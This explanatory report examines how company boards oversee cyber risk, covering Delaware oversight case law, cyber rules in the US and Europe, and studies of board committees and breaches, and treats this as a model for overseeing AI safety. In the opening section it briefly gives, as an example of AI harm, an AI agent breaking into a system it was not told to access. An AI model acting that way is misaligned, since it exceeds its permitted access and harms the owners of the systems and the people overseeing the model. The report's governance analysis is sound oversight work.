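# Board Oversight of Cyber Risk as a Model for Board Oversight of AI Safety and Security

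## How boards oversee cyber risk

A board of directors is legally responsible for directing a company and supervising its executives. Over the past two decades, that job has come to include overseeing cyber risk, the chance that intruders steal a company's data or stop its systems from working. Boards set up committees for it, looked for directors who understood it, asked security chiefs to report to them and paid for audits. AI companies are now copying these arrangements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight, in September 2026. Whether the practices worked in cyber security therefore matters for AI. If companies with diligent boards suffered as many break-ins as other companies, an AI developer has little reason to expect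 better from the same arrangements.

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI security means protecting models and systems from theft and intrusion. It is close to ordinary cyber security, except that the target may be a file of model parameters instead of a customer database. AI safety means preventing harm from a model's behaviour or use, such as when a model helps someone attack a hospital's network or an AI agent breaks into a system it was not told to access. Companies' experience with hackers applies fairly directly to AI security, but it is harder to determine how far it applies to AI safety.

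Boards were slow to take up cyber risk, and companies treated security as a technical matter for the IT department. *Too Busy to Monitor?* (Hsu and Wang, 2021) recounts that Nolan and McFarlan were among the first to argue that directors should oversee information technology, and that the more than fifty chief information officers Andriole surveyed thought their boards did rather little of it. In late 2013, the US retailer Target suffered one of the largest data breaches in its industry. The chief executive resigned, and Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, called for the removal of several directors for failing to ensure that the company managed the risk. Directors at other companies could see that they might lose their seats too. Cyber risk has since become a standing item on board agendas, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles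 of corporate governance with the G20, singles out digital security as a risk that boards should watch.

### What a board can and cannot do

Boards have little time. The *2025 US Board Index* (2025), an annual review of S&P 500 boards by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, found that these large US companies' boards met an average of 7.1 times a year. About a third met five times or fewer. A board that spent half an hour on cyber risk at every meeting would spend about three and a half hours a year on it. The average number of meetings has fallen from 8.1 in 2015, even though boards took on oversight of cyber risk over the same decade.

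The average board has 10.7 members, and 86% of directors are independent, meaning they are not executives and have no material tie to the company beyond the board seat. Most have expertise in fields other than computing. By Spencer Stuart's count, 31% of independent directors are current or former chief executives and 28% come from finance. They sit on an average of 2.1 public company boards, so they usually have other companies to oversee.

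Boards still have considerable authority. According to the OECD, the board selects and can replace the chief executive, reviews budgets and major spending, sets executives' pay, and decides what kinds and amounts of risk the company will accept (its "risk appetite"). It can also demand reports. To improve security, a board could tie part of the chief executive's bonus to fixing known weaknesses, or refuse to approve an acquisition until someone has checked the other company's network.

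Directors learn about their company's cyber security mostly from the people whose work they are supposed to judge. A chief executive who wants to launch a product on time has some reason to describe its security favourably, even without lying, and a director with three and a half hours a year has few ways of noticing. The OECD acknowledges that non-executive directors do not usually have the same access to information as a company's key managers. It suggests giving them direct access to staff such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and letting them take outside advice at the company's expense. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, imposes an oversight duty, under which directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system for central risks and heed its warnings.

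### The four board practices

Boards have mostly responded by trying to make more time or get better information. Much of this effort consists of four practices: a dedicated committee, an expert director, a direct reporting line and independent assurance.

A board committee is a small group of directors to which the board assigns a defined task. Every S&P 500 company has an audit committee, and *What is the role of the board-level technology committee?* (Harrast and Swaney, 2019) explains that technology risk falls to this committee by default, although many people think audit committees already have too much to do. A dedicated committee has fewer other subjects to cover. Some boards have one that advises them on digital security risks and the company's digital transformation, but the full board remains responsible for the decisions.

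A technology committee is an unreliable sign that a board has directors who study cyber risk. Spencer Stuart found that 18% of S&P 500 boards had a science and technology committee in 2025, twice the share in 2015, and that 11% had a risk committee, mostly in finance, where regulators require them. But when Harrast and Swaney read the charters of 50 technology committees, fewer than half covered operational risk, the category that includes data breaches. The committees focused mainly on technology in the company's products. Differences between industries fit this finding: 45% of healthcare companies have a science and technology committee, compared with 20% of information technology companies, and a drug maker's committee presumably focuses on drug development. If the proportion in those 50 charters still held, fewer than one in ten large companies would have a technology committee responsible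 for overseeing breaches, though this is a rough guess from a small and ageing sample.

An expert director is a board member with professional experience of the risk. A retailer might appoint a bank's former chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs a company's security programme. Such a person knows which questions a presentation leaves unanswered. Boards do not seem to make recruiting expert directors a priority. The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed about 600 directors of US public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026). Only 27% rated specialised expertise, in fields such as cyber security or AI, as very important in their next board candidate, while 81% said the same of fit with the board's culture and ways of working. Yet among directors who wanted a colleague replaced, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from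 21% a year earlier. PwC sells advice to boards, so it has an interest in finding that they need help, but Spencer Stuart's count of former chief executives and finance people suggests much the same.

An officer's reporting line is the person or body they answer to and can tell about problems. A CISO may report to the chief information officer, who has projects that security work can delay. With a direct line to the board, the CISO might meet the audit committee every quarter and report a serious weakness without first clearing it with the chief information officer. Banks offer a precedent. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, notes that regulators may require a chief risk officer or chief compliance officer to have a direct line to the board, most often in regulated finance.

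Independent assurance means that internal auditors or outside assessors check whether controls work, and that they do not run those controls themselves. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as a backup routine or a rule about who may open which files. The head of internal audit might, for example, test whether the company can restore its systems from backup, then report the result to the directors without managers present. The IIA expects boards to allow such private sessions.

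### The three lines model

Internal auditors have a standard scheme for who does what, called the three lines model. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and its controls. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which tests the whole arrangement and reports to the board. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page records that a new version, aimed mainly at boards, replaced the earlier paper on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is the same.

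Suppose a company requires every system administrator to log in with a physical security key as well as a password. IT staff, the first line, hand out the keys and switch off the old logins. A security risk team in the second line writes the rule, tracks how many accounts comply, and challenges managers who want exceptions. Internal audit, the third line, tries to get into a sample of accounts without a key and reports the results to the board.

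Of the three lines, only internal audit is independent of management. To protect that independence, the IIA's earlier paper has the board hire and fire the head of internal audit, approve the audit plan and pay for it. Auditors must also decline to give assurance on anything they run or recently ran. The paper describes second-line roles that form part of management's decisions as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". Many CISOs work in both of the first two lines, running some security tools while policing how other departments behave. A direct line to the board makes a CISO's bad news more likely to get through, but it does not make the CISO independent, so a board that hears about the security programme only from the CISO still lacks an independent account of it.

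A company can have all three lines and still give its directors a confusing picture of its risks. *The Case for Integrated Assurance*, a briefing for boards from the IIA (2026), cites a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to auditors, of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. About 60% of their organisations had not begun to integrate the work and reporting of these functions or were at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature system. Directors of the rest may well get several reports on overlapping risks and have to fit them together themselves.

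### From the boardroom to the breach

A board practice can stop an attacker only indirectly. It first has to win the directors' attention. That attention has to lead to a budget for security and authority for the people in charge of it. Those people then have to use both to put working controls in place, and the controls have to make breaches rarer or smaller.

In the security key example, the directors learn from an audit that several hundred administrator accounts still need only a password. They approve the money for keys and let the CISO cut off any department that misses the deadline. The company issues the keys and disables password-only logins. Some months later, a criminal buys one of the company's passwords but cannot log in without a key.

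A board's effort to reduce cyber risk can fail at any step. Directors may ask a good question and record it in the minutes, but nothing follows. The company may buy a product that its staff never finish installing. Or every security key may work, but a criminal gets in through a supplier. Even if each step is fairly reliable, the whole sequence may not be. Suppose a practice wins real attention 70% of the time, that attention leads to budget and authority 70% of the time, and the steps to working controls and then to fewer breaches each succeed equally often. The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. These numbers are invented, and companies can also achieve good security without relying on their boards.

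Researchers can measure any link in this chain, and they tend to measure the ones with available data. Directors can describe in interviews how much attention they pay to cyber risk, companies keep records of their budgets, and auditors can test controls. Evidence about an early link does not establish the last one. For example, a board may discuss security far more after it sets up a committee, even if attackers still get in just as often.

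The opposite approach is to compare boards directly with breaches, without examining what happens in between. Hsu and Wang did this for directors' workloads. They reasoned that directors with several board seats have less time to learn how each company protects its information. The study matched data on the boards of US public companies from 2003 to 2011 with a public database of security incidents. It measured how busy a board was by treating companies as a network in which a shared director links two boards. A company scored high if its directors also sat on the boards of other high-scoring companies. Companies with busier boards had more reported incidents, and the association was stronger for independent directors alone.

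This result could mean that directors' attention matters. It could also arise because well-connected companies are more prominent and so attract more attackers and more journalists. Hsu and Wang controlled for the number of employees, profitability, industry and several features of the board, which weakens the second explanation but does not rule it out. They did not observe budgets or security controls, so they could not check whether busy directors had approved weaker security.

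Reported breaches are also an imperfect measure of security. Hsu and Wang counted reported incidents because, they say, neither insiders nor outsiders can directly observe how effective a company's security is. Most statistical work on the subject does something similar. These counts include only breaches that somebody detected and disclosed, so they miss an intruder who copies files and leaves unnoticed. A board that pays for better monitoring may therefore see its company's count rise in the first year, which would make its oversight look less effective in such data.

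## What the law requires of boards on cyber risk

Delaware's oversight duty is the main way shareholders of US companies can hold directors personally responsible for failing to prevent a disaster. It is a general duty with no requirements specific to computers, and two prominent attempts to use it after a hack both failed. Regulators have also written rules on what boards must do about cyber security, and some of the European rules can be enforced against directors personally.

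### The oversight duty

Lawyers also call it the Caremark duty, after a 1996 ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides company disputes. Caremark was a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must judge in good faith that the company's reporting system will bring them the right information in time, but that they could decide how detailed the system should be. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) quotes his very high bar for liability, a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and his remark that such a claim is possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

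In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* and gave it the form that courts still use. A bank had paid $50 million in fines because its employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law, and a shareholder sued the directors. The court held that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring "red flags" (clear warnings of illegality or serious trouble). Lawyers call these the two prongs of the duty. The bank's directors won because they had set up a compliance programme and received regular reports on it.

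Under either prong, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A director who skims a report and misses a warning is careless, while one who reads that the company is breaking the law and decides to do nothing about it is acting in bad faith. The difference matters because Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, but not for bad faith, and such clauses are very common.

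Shareholders also face a procedural hurdle. They sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, but the board normally decides whether the company sues. To bypass the board, shareholders must give specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. Judges decide this at the start, from the complaint and whatever minutes and board papers the shareholders have obtained, and most cases end there. The rulings below therefore settle whether a suit could go ahead, and none is a verdict after a trial.

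### Mission critical risks

Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria bacteria in its products killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the board's minutes for that year mention none of them. The directors did hear in September that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They had no committee for food safety, no regular time for it on the agenda and no rule requiring managers to send them safety reports.

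The directors answered that the company had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited its plants and that managers kept the board informed about "operational issues". Chief Justice Strine was not persuaded, because the manuals and inspections showed what management did, while the board had apparently made no effort to find out whether the ice cream was safe. Food safety was "mission critical" for this company, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed.

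The standard of fault is still bad faith when a risk is mission critical, but a board's silence about such a risk is harder to explain innocently. For example, an ice cream company's board never discussing contamination would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than its never discussing office furniture.

Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. No board committee was directly responsible for monitoring airplane safety, according to Mondaq's *Boeing decision suggests importance of board oversight over critical risks and operations*. *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the suit survived under both prongs because shareholders had adequately alleged that the board lacked a reporting system for safety and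 failed to respond properly to red flags, including press reports about the crashes.

Boeing settled the shareholder suit, and the company received $237.5 million. The board set up an independent safety committee, committed to having at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and created an internal safety organisation that reports to the committee. The suit thus produced three of the four board practices: a dedicated committee, expert directors and a direct reporting line.

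Then, in January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the work. Shareholders sued again, and on 13 August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). The board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including some meetings in response to the accident.

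The shareholders listed dozens of red flags, taken from 95 pages of allegations about routine reports to the board. Vice Chancellor Zurn thought that this treated good practice as evidence of disloyalty. Many of the reports described general difficulties, such as an inexperienced workforce, and included management's plans for dealing with them. Others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. The law firm Skadden told its clients in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) that bad faith remains difficult to plead, even after an event that makes headlines.

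The two Boeing cases are a warning against judging oversight by legal outcomes. After the crashes, Boeing's board built roughly what the law required and its shareholders wanted, which protected the directors in court but did not prevent the accident. One accident cannot show that the committee was useless, since nobody knows what would have happened without it, but the court did not need to decide whether the committee had made aircraft safer.

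### The Marriott and SolarWinds suits

Marriott bought the hotel company Starwood in September 2016. Intruders had been inside Starwood's reservation database since 2014, and Marriott discovered them only in September 2018. The breach exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests. A pension fund sued Marriott's directors and several executives, which led to the ruling *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (Will, 2021).

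Some of the facts counted against the board. It had ranked cyber security as the company's top risk for 2016, yet it ordered no specific examination of Starwood's security before the purchase. In February 2017 it learned that Starwood did not require its hotels to meet the card industry's security standard or to encrypt card data all the way from the payment terminal. An executive said the company would immediately start fixing one of the gaps, the lack of tokenization (replacing sensitive data with harmless symbols), but the full board did not hear about the work again until a year later.

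The claim about the purchase was filed after the three-year limit. The other claims failed under both prongs. Marriott clearly had a reporting system, since the board and its audit committee received regular reports on cyber risk and the company used outside consultants and auditors. The directors had not consciously ignored a warning, because managers had told them that repairs were under way. Vice Chancellor Will conceded that the repair plan was probably too slow in hindsight, but she distinguished a flawed effort from a deliberate failure to act.

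SolarWinds sells software that other organisations use to manage their computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, and the attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, including US government agencies. SolarWinds's board, as described in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), had done much less than Marriott's. Two committees were responsible for cyber security, and managers briefed one of them in February 2019. The company used the password "solarwinds123" for part of the 26 months between its stock market listing and the discovery of the attack. Over those 26 months, neither committee reported to the full board on cyber security, and the full board never discussed it.

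Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cyber security is mission critical for online service providers, but he dismissed the suit. Both committees existed, and one had discussed cyber security and then written it into its charter. Poor reporting from a committee to the board was not an "utter failure" to set up a reporting system. An outsider had reported the password to the company's IT staff in November 2019, but the complaint did not say that anyone had told the directors, and they could not have ignored in bad faith a problem they did not know about. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal the following year in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*.

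So a board that heard about cyber risk regularly and a board that heard nothing for 26 months both had the lawsuits against them dismissed. The duty requires only that a board make some attempt at oversight, and almost any company with a working committee will meet it. A dismissal is therefore very weak evidence that a board oversaw security well.

The duty may also give directors some odd incentives. Once a company has some kind of reporting system, a director who never hears about a weakness is legally safer than one who hears about it and does nothing. Because shareholders build their cases from board papers, those papers also become a defence. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021), in *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, suggested that, for litigation purposes, documenting oversight might matter even more than the reminder to carry it out. Minutes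 can show that a presentation took place, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone understood it.

### Breaking the law and misjudging a risk

The distinction between legal risk and business risk was an obstacle in both cyber suits. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Suppose a company has $5 million and can spend it on detecting intruders or on a new warehouse. If the directors choose the warehouse and hackers break in, they may have chosen badly, but shareholders appoint them to weigh such risks, and judges are reluctant to reassess that choice in hindsight. Directors are not free, however, to let the company break the law.

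Blue Bell operated under detailed food safety regulations, and Boeing under aviation safety rules. The shareholders of Marriott and SolarWinds struggled to point to an equivalent. Marriott's card security standard came from contracts with payment companies, so falling short of it was not illegal. SolarWinds' shareholders relied on a non-binding stock exchange guide and on guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC guidance covered what companies tell investors and set no requirements for how they manage cyber risk. Britain's data protection regulator did fine Marriott £18.4 million over the breach, but Will found no facts suggesting that the directors had knowingly allowed a violation.

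Plaintiffs also faced the difficulty that hackers had committed the crimes and the companies were victims. In the SolarWinds case, the Delaware Court of Chancery doubted whether an attack by outsiders is connected closely enough to a board's conduct to make directors liable. It left that question open, along with whether the duty of oversight covers pure business risk at all. No Delaware court had by then imposed liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk, although Vice Chancellor Glasscock could imagine an extreme case in which one might.

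Binding cyber security rules could change this. If an insurer's directors read in their security chief's annual report that the company lacks a login protection required by state regulations, and they do nothing about it for two years, they are no longer making a judgement about spending. Shareholders suing the directors would still have to show bad faith and connect the lapse to a break-in, but they would have the illegality that was missing from the Marriott and SolarWinds suits.

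### Rules that name boards

The SEC's July 2023 rule mostly requires companies to describe what they do about cyber risk. As adopted, it required public companies to explain in their annual reports how the board oversees cyber risk, name any committee responsible, and say how that committee learns about the risk. They also had to describe management's role and relevant expertise, and to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors. A company whose board did nothing could comply by saying so, although few companies would want to disclose that.

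The SEC's 2022 draft would also have required companies to disclose whether any director had cyber security expertise, with names and details. Critics objected that this would push boards to recruit from a small pool of specialists. The SEC dropped the idea, reasoning that managers do most of the work of designing and running security, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee them without being specialists. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study of 1,000 randomly chosen US public companies, fewer than 15% of which disclosed having a director with cyber security experience. The study also included interviews with directors and security chiefs. The article disagrees with the SEC's reasoning and argues that boards without such experience tend towards symbolic oversight.

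The SEC can take action against companies or individuals over misleading disclosures. In October 2023, it sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, under older rules over the company's statements about security. Brown had helped give the 2019 committee briefing. The SEC did not sue the directors. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. In January 2026, the SEC's chairman invited comments on reducing the wider set of disclosure requirements that includes the 2023 board rule.

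New York's financial regulator requires more of boards. Its cyber security regulation, Part 500, applies to the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. Amendments adopted in November 2023 require the board or an equivalent body to understand cyber security well enough to oversee it, with the help of advisers if necessary. The board must regularly review management's reports and confirm that the security programme has enough resources. The CISO must report to it in writing at least once a year, including on plans to fix serious weaknesses. The largest companies also need independent audits.

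The regulation backs this up by requiring the company's highest-ranking executive and its CISO to sign a filing every April. They must certify that the company materially complied during the previous year, or admit that it did not and explain what it will fix. The last of the 2023 amendments took effect in November 2025, so the filing due in April 2026 was the first to cover all of them. Penalties generally fall on the licensed company. Part 500 sets no separate fine for directors, but the two people who sign have a personal reason to make sure the filing is accurate.

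European law puts more pressure on individuals. NIS2, an EU directive adopted in 2022, covers sectors such as energy, transport, healthcare and cloud computing. Article 20 requires a company's management body to approve its cyber security measures, oversee their implementation and take training. Members of that body can be liable if the company breaks the directive's security requirements. For the most important companies, member states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If other measures fail, authorities can also seek to temporarily ban the chief executive from managerial functions.

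NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and a director's legal exposure depends on the country. Many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing those laws. In countries where companies have two boards, such as Germany, the directive's term "management body" can mean only the executives' board, not the supervisory board that oversees it. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2, mainly to simplify compliance.

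The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It gives boards the longest list of duties of any of these rules. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for the company's information technology risks. The body must set the company's tolerance for disruption, approve plans for continuing business after an attack, allocate a budget, approve technology audit plans and review how the company uses outside suppliers. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date through regular training. DORA also requires EU countries to let regulators penalise members of the management body for the company's breaches, subject to conditions in national law.

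Britain's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, published in April 2025, is voluntary and carries no penalty. Under the code, boards of medium and large organisations should take responsibility for risk management, strategy, people, incident planning and assurance. For example, they should receive formal reports at least quarterly and make sure the company rehearses its response to an attack every year. SolarWinds' board met its duty under Delaware law but would have fallen well short of the code's standard for quarterly reporting.

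None of these five rules requires a separate cyber committee or a director who has worked in security. Lawmakers have focused on reports, training, approvals and, in finance, audits. That may be sensible, since a small bank could struggle to recruit an expert director, but it means that boards follow two of the four practices more by choice and custom than because the law requires them.

The rules show what lawmakers expect, but they are not evidence that companies that comply suffer fewer breaches. Counts of reported breaches are an especially poor test of this, because some of the rules require companies to report more. New York requires companies to notify the regulator of many incidents within 72 hours, and NIS2 requires an early warning of significant ones within 24 hours.

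## Statistical studies of board committees

Companies whose boards have a technology committee report more security breaches than companies without one. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) found this in data from 2005 to 2014, and later studies with other samples have mostly agreed. This may not be evidence against the committees, because a breach can prompt a board to set one up, a committee can help a company find breaches it would have missed, and the companies that set up committees may be the ones hackers most want to attack.

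### Technology committees and reported breaches

In Higgs and colleagues' data, the association came mostly from attacks by outsiders and from young committees. As a committee became more established, its company became less likely to report a breach. Higgs and colleagues suggest that companies create these committees partly to signal to investors that they can detect and respond to intrusions.

These studies rest on very few cases. *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) covers 9,633 company-years (one company in one year) from the S&P 1500, a broad index of US companies, between 2005 and 2013, with 127 reported breaches. Only 230 company-years had a technology committee, and about five of the breaches fell in those. The breach rate was therefore 2.2% a year with a committee and 1.3% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. If two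 of the five breaches had gone unreported, the rates would have been about equal. In the full model, which adjusts for size, profitability and other traits, committees were also associated with more breaches, but that result depends on the same few cases.

The studies are also less independent of each other than they look. Haislip and colleagues followed Higgs and colleagues in taking their breach data from a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US non-profit, and Robert Pinsker co-wrote both papers.

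Frank's doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, which included 1,080 confirmed breaches. Frank examined technology committees, cyber security committees and directors with various backgrounds. Most were associated with more breaches, although Frank had expected fewer.

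Having a technology committee is also an imprecise measure of whether a board oversees cyber risk. Haislip and colleagues searched for committees with "technology" in the name and then confirmed in company filings that they existed. Harrast and Swaney read the charters of such committees and found that many deal mainly with products. The accounting firm EY (2024) found that 81% of Fortune 100 companies assign cyber risk to the audit committee, up from 61% in 2018. A study that looks for technology committees may well credit a drug maker with cyber oversight when its committee discusses laboratory software, and miss a retailer whose audit committee questions the CISO every quarter.

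### Reverse causality

Companies with technology committees can show a higher breach rate simply because some of them set up the committee in response to a breach. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, none has a technology committee at the start of the year. Hackers break into 20 of them, and five of those respond by setting up a committee before December. Of the other 980 companies, 20 set one up for unrelated reasons. A researcher looking at the whole year finds that five of the 25 companies with a committee, or 20%, suffered a breach, compared with 15 of the 975 without one, or about 1.5%. The rate is thirteen times as high among companies with a committee, even though all five of their breaches happened before the committee existed.

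Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied 307 successful attacks on 224 US companies between 2005 and 2017. They matched companies that had lost people's financial information, such as card numbers, with similar companies in the same industry that had not been attacked, and compared the three years before each attack with the three years after. The victims became 19 percentage points more likely than the matched companies to have a board or committee that explicitly monitored company-wide risk. Almost all of the increase came from companies assigning this monitoring to a committee.

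Boards also revise the duties of existing committees. The American Accounting Association's research summary *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* reports that companies with a past breach were more likely to spell out responsibility for IT in the audit committee's charter.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by recording which companies had a committee at the start of the year and counting only later breaches. But some of the companies that Kamiya and colleagues studied suffered several attacks, and a company that sets up a committee after its first breach may suffer another because the same weaknesses remain. A breach can also begin years before anyone finds it. The Starwood breach went unnoticed from 2014 to 2018. If Marriott had founded a committee in 2016, the data would have counted it as failing to prevent a breach that began two years earlier.

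Reverse causality would explain why Higgs and colleagues found the association mainly among young committees. If boards create committees soon after a breach, young committees will tend to be at companies that were recently breached.

### Better detection

The number of reported breaches is the number of actual breaches multiplied by the share that the company finds, assuming that it discloses all of those. In this invented example, a committee prevents some breaches and also gets the company to pay for better monitoring:

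| | 1,000 companies without a committee | 1,000 companies with a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that suffer a breach | 100 | 70 |
| Share of breaches found | 40% | 80% |
| Reported breaches | 40 | 56 |

Actual breaches are 30% lower with a committee, but reported breaches are 40% higher. A researcher who could see only reported breaches would conclude that committees do harm. Even if detection did not double, the companies with committees would report more breaches than the other companies' 40 as long as they found at least 58% of their 70 actual breaches.

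A little direct evidence links board committees to better detection. Xu, Liu and Li (2023), in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, studied public companies that suffered breaches between 2010 and 2021 and found that those with a technology committee identified them sooner. The results are preliminary. The study had not yet accounted for other ways in which companies with committees might differ, and its sample excludes breaches that were never discovered. If the result holds up, some of the extra reported breaches may be a good sign, because intruders who are discovered sooner can usually take less.

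Haislip and colleagues interpret their result as better detection. But they also found that companies whose finance chiefs had IT expertise reported fewer breaches, and they interpret that as better prevention. They had predicted both results, which makes their interpretations somewhat more credible. Even so, a count of reported breaches cannot separate the effects of detection and prevention, and a researcher who accepts both interpretations can find a benefit whether reported breaches rise or fall.

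Disclosure law solves part of the problem. In *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, an earlier version of the same study, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) explain that they used breaches of personal information because US state laws require companies to tell the people affected. A company that finds such a breach therefore has much less choice about reporting it. However, companies cannot report breaches they have not noticed, and the laws do not help count thefts of other things, such as source code or product designs.

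### Greater exposure

Companies that attract more attackers may also be more likely to have a technology committee. An online retailer with 50 million stored card numbers is a better target than a gravel producer, and its board has more reason to want a committee.

Kamiya and colleagues found that cyberattacks were more common at larger companies, Fortune 500 members and companies with high market valuations. They also found some evidence that more profitable companies suffered more attacks. In a study of S&P 500 companies, Premuroso and Bhattacharya found that those with higher profits and better governance ratings were more likely to form technology committees. Profitability may therefore make both committees and attacks more likely, in which case the two would be correlated even if committees had no effect on security.

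Researchers can adjust for profits and size because companies publish them, but it is much harder to adjust for how many card numbers a company stores or how many of its systems face the internet. A company's exposure to attack can also change quickly. For example, a retailer that moves most of its sales online may set up a technology committee in the same year that it becomes an attractive target for attackers.

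Exposure does not easily explain the difference between young and established committees, though. A large, profitable company usually stays large and profitable as its committee ages, so it should keep having many breaches. Reverse causality fits the pattern better. Detection also fits better if a new committee pays for a search that uncovers old intrusions and leaves fewer to find later. Another possibility is that committees take a few years to learn the job and then start preventing breaches. The published results do not show how much each explanation contributes.

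### Studies that find fewer breaches

The evidence is more favorable for risk committees than for technology committees. In a sample of more than 40,000 company-years, Kamiya and colleagues found that companies with a risk committee were less likely to suffer a successful cyberattack, after adjusting for size, industry and other traits. Board features such as size, the proportion of outside directors and whether the chief executive also chaired the board made no detectable difference.

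This is the most encouraging result in the cyber studies, because these companies looked better even though reverse causality, better detection and greater exposure would all tend to make companies with committees look worse. Their committees' work may also have been more relevant to cyber risk, since a risk committee's job is to ask what could go wrong, while a technology committee may spend its meetings on new products. But a cautious company may choose to have both a risk committee and good security, in which case adding a committee to a careless company might do very little.

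Frank tried to account for such differences with fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself over time. This removes the influence of anything about a company that stays the same, such as its industry or a lasting habit of caution. With this method, cyber security committees were associated with significantly fewer breaches, the opposite of what the simpler comparison had suggested. In a master's thesis, Meeuwisse also found fewer breaches at companies with a cyber committee.

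Reverse causality can also distort fixed-effects estimates, but in the committee's favour. Suppose Frank's data followed a company for ten years, and the company suffered a breach in year five and set up a cyber security committee in year six. If it had no further breach, the committee would appear to have reduced breaches from one in five years to none in five. But only about 1.5% of the company-years in Frank's sample contain a breach, so a second one was unlikely whatever the board did. A useless committee can therefore look harmful when researchers compare companies with each other, and helpful when they compare a company with its own past. This makes Frank's reversal fairly weak evidence that the committees worked.

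Outside security ratings avoid some of the problems with reported breaches, because a company can get a low score without detecting or disclosing a breach. Bitsight, a company that sells these ratings, scores organisations on signs it can observe from the internet, such as machines that communicate with known criminal networks, outdated software and services left open to the public. However, the ratings miss most of what happens inside the network, including whether the backups work and whether a former employee can still log in.

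Diligent's *Strengthen security, boost company performance with effective board oversight* describes a study by Diligent and Bitsight. The study found that companies with specialised audit or risk committees had better security and higher shareholder returns, and that companies with better security scores also had higher returns. Diligent sells software to boards, and both Diligent and Bitsight gain if boards spend more time on cyber risk. The association with shareholder returns is, if anything, a reason for more suspicion. Security is a small part of most businesses, so it seems more likely that successful companies can afford good security and well-staffed committees than that a committee's work on security noticeably raises the share price.

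### Share prices after a breach

Committees may matter more to investors after a breach. Higgs and colleagues found that after an attack by outsiders, share prices fell less at companies with a technology committee. They measured the abnormal return, which is the change in a company's share price beyond what the change in the wider market would predict.

Kamiya and colleagues found something similar for board attention to risk. The abnormal return over the three days around the announcement of an attack averaged −0.84%. It was about 4 percentage points lower at companies with no sign that the board or a committee monitored company-wide risk than at the others. That gap is several times the average loss, but it comes from only 165 attacks and is weakly statistically significant. In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) again report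 smaller losses where the board had paid more attention to risk before the attack.

For 75 attacks that led to a fall in the share price, Kamiya and colleagues found that the known costs of investigations, repairs, lawsuits and fines came to about 1% of the lost market value. The rest presumably reflects what investors expected to happen next, such as customers leaving. A committee might reassure investors because it makes the company better at recovering, or because it looks responsible. The share price also leaves out most of the harm to customers, who may spend months dealing with fraud without costing the company anything.

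### When the law requires a committee

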